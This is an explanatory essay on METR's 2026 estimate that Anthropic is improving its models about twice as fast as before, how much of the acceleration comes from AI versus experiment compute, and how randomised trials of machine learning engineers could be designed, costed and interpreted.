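If AI makes a company's researchers much faster, the company's models should improve faster too. METR tested this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

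The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds a lot of uncertainty beyond the statistical interval. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

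Outsiders can't easily check this, because some of the models are unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with otherwise the same pace as before. The internal models' scores are hard to reconcile with that pattern, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

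Anthropic's estimates have moved in the same direction. In April 2026 the company described the effect of AI as "well short of" doubling its overall progress. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. All these estimates draw on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates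 would be.

The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. METR guesses about 80%, and thinks other factors probably influenced the early part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

Anthropic's redactions included METR's reasons for settling on 80%, so the public can't see them. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that METR had more evidence, but can't judge how good it was.

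### How much computing power explains

The strongest public challenge to the 80% concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers who can suddenly produce more ideas and code need more computing power to test them, so a sensible company would provide it. Tadepalli borrows a model from Greenblatt:

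software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also multiplies experiment computing by K, progress increases by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and computing for 45%. Applying this split to METR's estimate gives AI 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% of the acceleration, which is why Tadepalli puts its share below half.

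METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this argument, because a company can give its researchers more computing power for small experiments without using more for its main training runs. There is a lot of new computing power to share out. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total also covers training and serving customers, and steady growth of 4 times a year would help explain why progress continued, not why it sped up. Tadepalli's explanation requires computing power for experiments to have grown faster than it used to.

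The disagreement is also partly about what to count as an effect of AI. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic had a reason to expand its experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. A comparison with what would have happened without AI could fairly include those extra experiments, but a measure of how much faster the engineers work should leave them out.

### From faster progress to faster engineers

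The assumption about computing power greatly affects what METR's result implies about engineers. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling progress requires labour to be 2^(1/0.55) = 3.5 times as productive if computing power for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as productive if that computing power also doubles.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, arrives at a much higher figure, roughly estimating that labour must be about 10 times as productive for overall progress to remain doubled after several months. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour,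 so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI then has to help more and more to keep up the new pace.

| Assumptions | Productivity of labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's weights, experiment computing doubles too | 2 times |
| Greenblatt's weights, no extra computing | 3.5 times |
| Cotra's model at the start of the acceleration | 4–9 times |
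| Cotra's model after several months | About 10 times |

Cotra notes that the last figure is close to the 12 times that staff informally reported, but calls it very uncertain. The match does little to confirm the figure, because the staff's number is a self-report and slightly different assumptions would have put the calculated one well below 12.

Even the lowest figure in the table is far above the time savings of 4% and 18% in METR's second trial, which correspond to working 1.04 and 1.22 times as fast. The difference is partly because models have improved a lot since the trial. It is also because the table's figures count experiments that agents run more or less by themselves as labour, whereas the trial measured how long a person took to finish a task. The comparison still suggests that a trial on open-source developers is a poor guide to how much AI now contributes at Anthropic.

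That conclusion depends on the acceleration being large and mostly due to AI. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 44% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by about 13%. METR would not be surprised by the 1.3 figure, and Tadepalli argues for the 44%. It seems unlikely that both are right, given how much more code Anthropic's staff are merging, but the published evidence does not rule it out.

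### Why company-wide figures can't identify the tasks

Suppose that, before AI, engineers at two companies split their time equally among infrastructure, distributed training, debugging and exploratory analysis. At the first company, AI halves the time each task takes. At the second, it cuts the time for infrastructure and exploratory analysis by 90%, but the time for distributed training and debugging by only 10%. Engineers at both companies now work twice as fast overall. A trial of debugging would find a 50% time saving at the first company and a 10% saving at the second, even though both companies improve their models at the same pace.

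METR's index reflects these tasks even less directly, because it measures how well finished models solve well-specified problems. A higher score could come from better training data, faster kernels, or a good idea one person had while Claude did the routine work.

Anthropic has given one public hint about where the gains are. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, it said the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." This fits the tests in which AI was weakest at choosing what to investigate. But engineering execution ranges from restarting a failed job to spending months redesigning how a run is split across 100,000 GPUs. A trial of short coding tasks would probably be a much better guide to the first than to the second.

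## Why trials on machine learning engineers are rare, and what one would need

A trial of the engineers who train frontier models could separately measure kinds of work that company-wide figures combine. Nobody has published one. The obstacles are mostly practical, and some grow as AI becomes more useful.

For a study led by the research institute RAND, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had met similar obstacles elsewhere. They had contacted 53 people with experience of trials on how access to AI changes human performance, and held the interviews in July and August 2025. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. More of these studies concerned biology than any other subject, so some of the lessons apply to machine learning only by analogy.

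### Few eligible people, whose time is expensive

For METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues looked for participants in several places, including among contributors to GitHub's 250 most popular projects. Fifty-one developers filled in an interest form and 16 took part. Far fewer people have kept a large training run going than have contributed to popular GitHub projects, and most of them have demanding jobs at companies that compete with each other.

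*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates the feasibility of trials on AI research tasks as "moderate", partly because skilled machine learning participants are expensive. One of the RAND interviewees had the same problem with lawyers and recruited law students instead. Using machine learning students in place of frontier engineers would also save money, but it would bring back the doubt about representativeness that the trial was meant to remove.

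Luca Righetti, who helped run a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory biology with or without AI, thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials matters more than the cost (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, but it also took four people more than a year. Righetti expects expert teams to be harder to recruit than novices.

A company could study its own engineers without recruiting anyone, but banning AI on some of their tasks would slow them down. The slowdown would be largest if AI helps a lot, which is also when the result would be most interesting. If AI has halved the time engineers need, banning it on half of their tasks makes the same work take 50% longer. If AI has saved them only 10% of their time, the ban makes the work take about 6% longer.

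### Secrecy

Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, though Paskov and colleagues tried repeatedly to reach more. They think limits on disclosure are the likely reason. The interviewees expected three of the 16 studies they discussed to remain unpublished because of commercial or security concerns.

A detailed list of what research engineers do all week would reveal to competitors which methods a company is working on. A trial's result could also be awkward. Chan and colleagues point out that if people with AI did much better than AI alone, this could undermine the marketing of AI agents, while the opposite result could add to public fears about unemployment.

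Outside researchers may have to accept the company's terms. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a nondisclosure agreement and a general right for Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Still, if a company can veto a trial's publication, readers can't know how many unwelcome results it has held back.

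### Long tasks, shared computing power and changing tools

The developers in METR's trial each finished about 15 issues, or roughly 31 hours of work. If each task had taken 16 hours, each developer would have produced about two results in the same time. Paskov and colleagues warn that a rigorous study of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion.

The tools are unlikely to stay the same for that long. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. A provider can also change a model without telling anyone, and one RAND interviewee noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison between working with and without AI may still be fair, but the result applies to a mixture of tools. An AI company could avoid this by freezing its own model for the length of the trial.

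Computing power can also distort a trial's result, because engineers with AI may launch more experiments as well as write code faster. If AI saved no labour but the engineers who had it used twice as many processors, their research progress would still rise by a factor of 2^0.45 = 1.37, under the weights that Ryan Greenblatt suggested for Redwood Research. Researchers who ignored computing power would wrongly attribute this 37% gain to AI. Greenblatt considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which would put the false gain between 23% and 62%.

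### Staff who will not work without AI

Some developers refused to take part in METR's second trial or withheld tasks from it, which damaged the trial so badly that METR now calls the method unreliable. The problem is probably worse at AI companies. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI.

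Even if those engineers agreed to work without AI, their unaided skills may have faded, a risk Becker and colleagues also note. If so, the trial would exaggerate how much the tools have added, though it would still fairly measure how much the company would lose if the tools disappeared tomorrow.

### METR's six alternatives

After the trouble with its second trial, METR listed six other ways to study productivity. They don't suit machine learning work equally well.

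Shorter, more intensive experiments should reduce refusals, since an engineer who won't give up AI for half of a month's tasks might work without it for two well-paid days. They would suit work on kernels, launch scripts and bugs that leave evidence in the logs. But they can't cover a fault that takes a week to reappear or a redesign of distributed training, so they would leave out much of the work that makes the question hard to answer.

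Observational data can cover that work, and companies already collect a lot of it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report contributor productivity, and OpenAI also reports the speed of experiments and success rates by task length. But these data lack a comparison group, so Kwa needed disputed economic assumptions to estimate the gain in research from merged code. Observation may be more useful for measuring how engineers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose automated time tracking for this, which could supply current weights for the reweighting formula but not the time shares from before AI.

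Questionnaires are cheap and can cover the whole job. METR hopes that careful wording, combined with studies of how people use their time, could make them informative. Anthropic's survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher shows how wording can go wrong. The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so people who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as people who thought it was 45%. METR also objected that Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk. Greenblatt would like a third party to survey the companies, and would rather hear from staff who understand the different meanings of "uplift" than from an unbiased sample. Selecting such staff would reduce confusion about the question, but people who think a lot about AI forecasts may share mistaken beliefs about their own speed.

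In a fixed-task experiment, all participants do the same task, some with AI and some without. They can't withhold tasks they would hate to do by hand, and researchers can compare several attempts at the same problem, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. AI companies can run such trials, since Anthropic randomised software developers to learn a Python library with or without AI. For machine learning, old bugs with known causes would make good tasks. But researchers would have to write down each bug's context for participants new to the project, and much of an engineer's advantage over AI may come from knowing context that is usually undocumented.

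Evaluations of agents need no engineers once the tasks exist, so researchers can repeat them with every new model. But they don't measure how much time AI saves a person, and many of the tasks are already too short for the latest models. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could, in principle, turn every such benchmark into a trial by having people do the tasks with and without AI. The trial would reuse the tasks and scoring, which take a lot of work to build.

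Randomising by person eases the problem of withheld tasks, though participants could still choose tasks to suit their condition, and it makes refusals a bigger problem. It also gives imprecise results with so few experts. Suppose 50 engineers take part, 25 in each group, and their normal working speeds have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural log scale. The standard error from these differences alone is 0.4 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from the measured ratio of the groups' speeds divided by 1.25 to that ratio multiplied by 1.25. Giving each engineer more tasks would not narrow this interval, but measuring their speeds beforehand would help. Even then, colleagues in the same office could pass AI-written scripts to people who are supposed to work without AI.

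Fixed tasks in short sessions are the most practical of these options for comparing kinds of machine learning work. Time tracking could then show how much each kind matters. Neither would provide much evidence about tasks that last for weeks.

### How many tasks a trial needs

METR's 246 tasks gave a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, a width of 37 points. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take about four times as many tasks, or 984.

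| Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours | Pay at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 2 | 492 | $74,000 |
| 984 | 2 | 1,968 | $295,000 |
| 984 | 16 | 15,744 | $2.4 million |

The last row amounts to about eight years of work for one engineer, or about eight weeks for each of 50 engineers. The pay is what METR offered open-source developers in 2025, but an hour of a frontier engineer's time is probably worth much more to the employer. The table also leaves out the costs of computing power and the staff who run the trial.

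These figures assume that machine learning tasks vary in length as much, proportionally, as METR's issues did, but they probably vary more. A jump in the loss can take 20 minutes to resolve if the cause is a damaged file, or two weeks if it is a processor that fails only occasionally. If the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale were one and a half times METR's, the trial would need 1.5² = 2.25 times as many tasks, which comes to 2,214 tasks and $5.3 million in pay.

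Becker and colleagues also reduced the noise by adjusting for how long developers had expected each issue to take. Those forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they accounted for very roughly 0.6² = 36% of the variation. An engineer can hardly forecast how long it will take to find an unknown fault. If the forecasts were useless and everything else stayed the same, the trial would need 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56 times as many tasks, or about 1,540.

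### A design that tests representativeness directly

A precise ratio for machine learning work would not show whether ordinary developer trials could have predicted it. To find out, a trial should have the same engineers do both machine learning work and ordinary development with the same AI tools.

The researchers would draw tasks at random from the company's work log, so that engineers couldn't offer only the ones they were happy to do without AI. They would draw equal numbers from experiment infrastructure, distributed training, debugging and exploratory analysis, and as many ordinary software tickets as all four together. They would then randomly choose which tasks allowed AI, separately within each kind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stratifying in this way on relevant variables, including participants' existing skill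 with AI. The records would still include anyone who refused a task after the draw, so that readers could see how much was missing.

Work logs have gaps, especially for exploratory analysis, because people seldom file a ticket before investigating why a score fell. The researchers could ask engineers at random times what question they were working on and add those questions to the list. A current log also contains tasks that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Engineers would need to mark these before the draw, since METR has shown that gains on such tasks can differ substantially from gains on tasks people already did.

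Every task would come with a fixed computing budget, the same with and without AI. Eight GPUs for a day at $2 an hour each cost $384, so 492 machine learning tasks would need at most about $190,000. But one full-scale replay for each of 123 debugging tasks would cost about $4 million, since a single replay on the 10,000-GPU cluster in the earlier example cost $33,000. The researchers would probably have to use smaller clusters for most tasks and disclose that they had.

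Participants will know whether they have AI, and the RAND interviewees saw no way to fully remove the effect of participants' expectations. But the judges can be kept unaware of who had AI, as the investigators were in the trial that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes. Someone could remove obvious traces of AI, such as its style of comments, and engineers from another team could then grade each result against one written standard. An exploratory analysis would pass if its explanation held up in a check that the judges had chosen beforehand.

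The researchers would count the engineer's active hours until the judges accepted the work, including time spent on repairs. A month later, they would add the time spent on bugs found since then. They would record elapsed time separately, because AI could save an engineer's labour without producing the experiment's result any sooner.

### What each result would mean

The main result would be a comparison of two time ratios:

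relative ratio = time ratio for machine learning work ÷ time ratio for ordinary tickets

The researchers would first use the reweighting formula to combine the results for the four kinds of machine learning work. A relative ratio clearly above 1 would suggest that trials overstate the gain, and one clearly below 1 that they understate it. To support the view that trial results apply, the whole interval would have to lie close to 1, say between 0.8 and 1.25. Failing to find a difference would not be enough, because a very small trial would almost always fail to find one.

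Comparing two ratios takes more data than measuring one. With 984 tasks, half of them tickets, equal weights for the four kinds of machine learning work and METR's level of variation, the relative ratio would be only as precise as METR's original estimate. If the relative ratio came out at 1, its interval would run from about 0.86 to 1.17, narrow enough to support the view that ticket results apply to machine learning work. At 16 hours for each machine learning task and two for each ticket, the work would take 8,856 hours and cost $1.3 million in pay. For a single kind of work, with 123 tasks, a measured ratio of 0.7 would have an interval from 0.56 to 0.87. The trial would therefore reveal a large difference between debugging and infrastructure but could easily miss a moderate one.

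The tickets also help separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the people and their tools. Suppose the ratio is 0.80 in a trial of outside developers at the same date, 0.60 for the company's engineers on ordinary tickets, and 0.72 for the same engineers on machine learning work. The relative ratio is 0.72 ÷ 0.60 = 1.2, so AI helps these engineers less with machine learning than with tickets. But 0.72 is still below 0.80, so the outside trial understates their gain on machine learning work. Both sides of the argument would be partly right, but a trial without the tickets would show only the difference between 0.72 and 0.80.

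### What a company might realistically agree to

A smaller version could use fixed tasks that each take about two hours. Each of thirty engineers would spend two days on four old bugs or infrastructure problems and four ordinary tickets, using AI for half of them. The 240 tasks would take 480 hours and cost $72,000 at METR's original rate. With METR's level of variation, an interval around a relative ratio of 1 would run from 0.73 to 1.37. Such a trial could show that AI is twice as useful for one kind of work as for the other, but not that it is about equally useful for both.

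The company could keep its data and still let outsiders design the analysis. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, the registration of a trial at a large technology firm, describes such an arrangement. The firm randomised which sales and support staff got AI tools over several quarters, then gave the tools to everyone, and the Stanford researchers saw only aggregate results. An AI company could go further and publish only the relative ratio, from which competitors would learn little about how fast its engineers work. The figure would be much more believable if the company agreed in advance to publish it whatever the result.

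If staff refused to work without AI even for two days, the company could randomise who gets a new model first. One RAND interviewee considers phased releases an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once anyway. The trial would compare the new model with the previous one on real work of any length. It could show whether a better model helps more with training runs than with tickets, but not how much time engineers save compared with working without AI.
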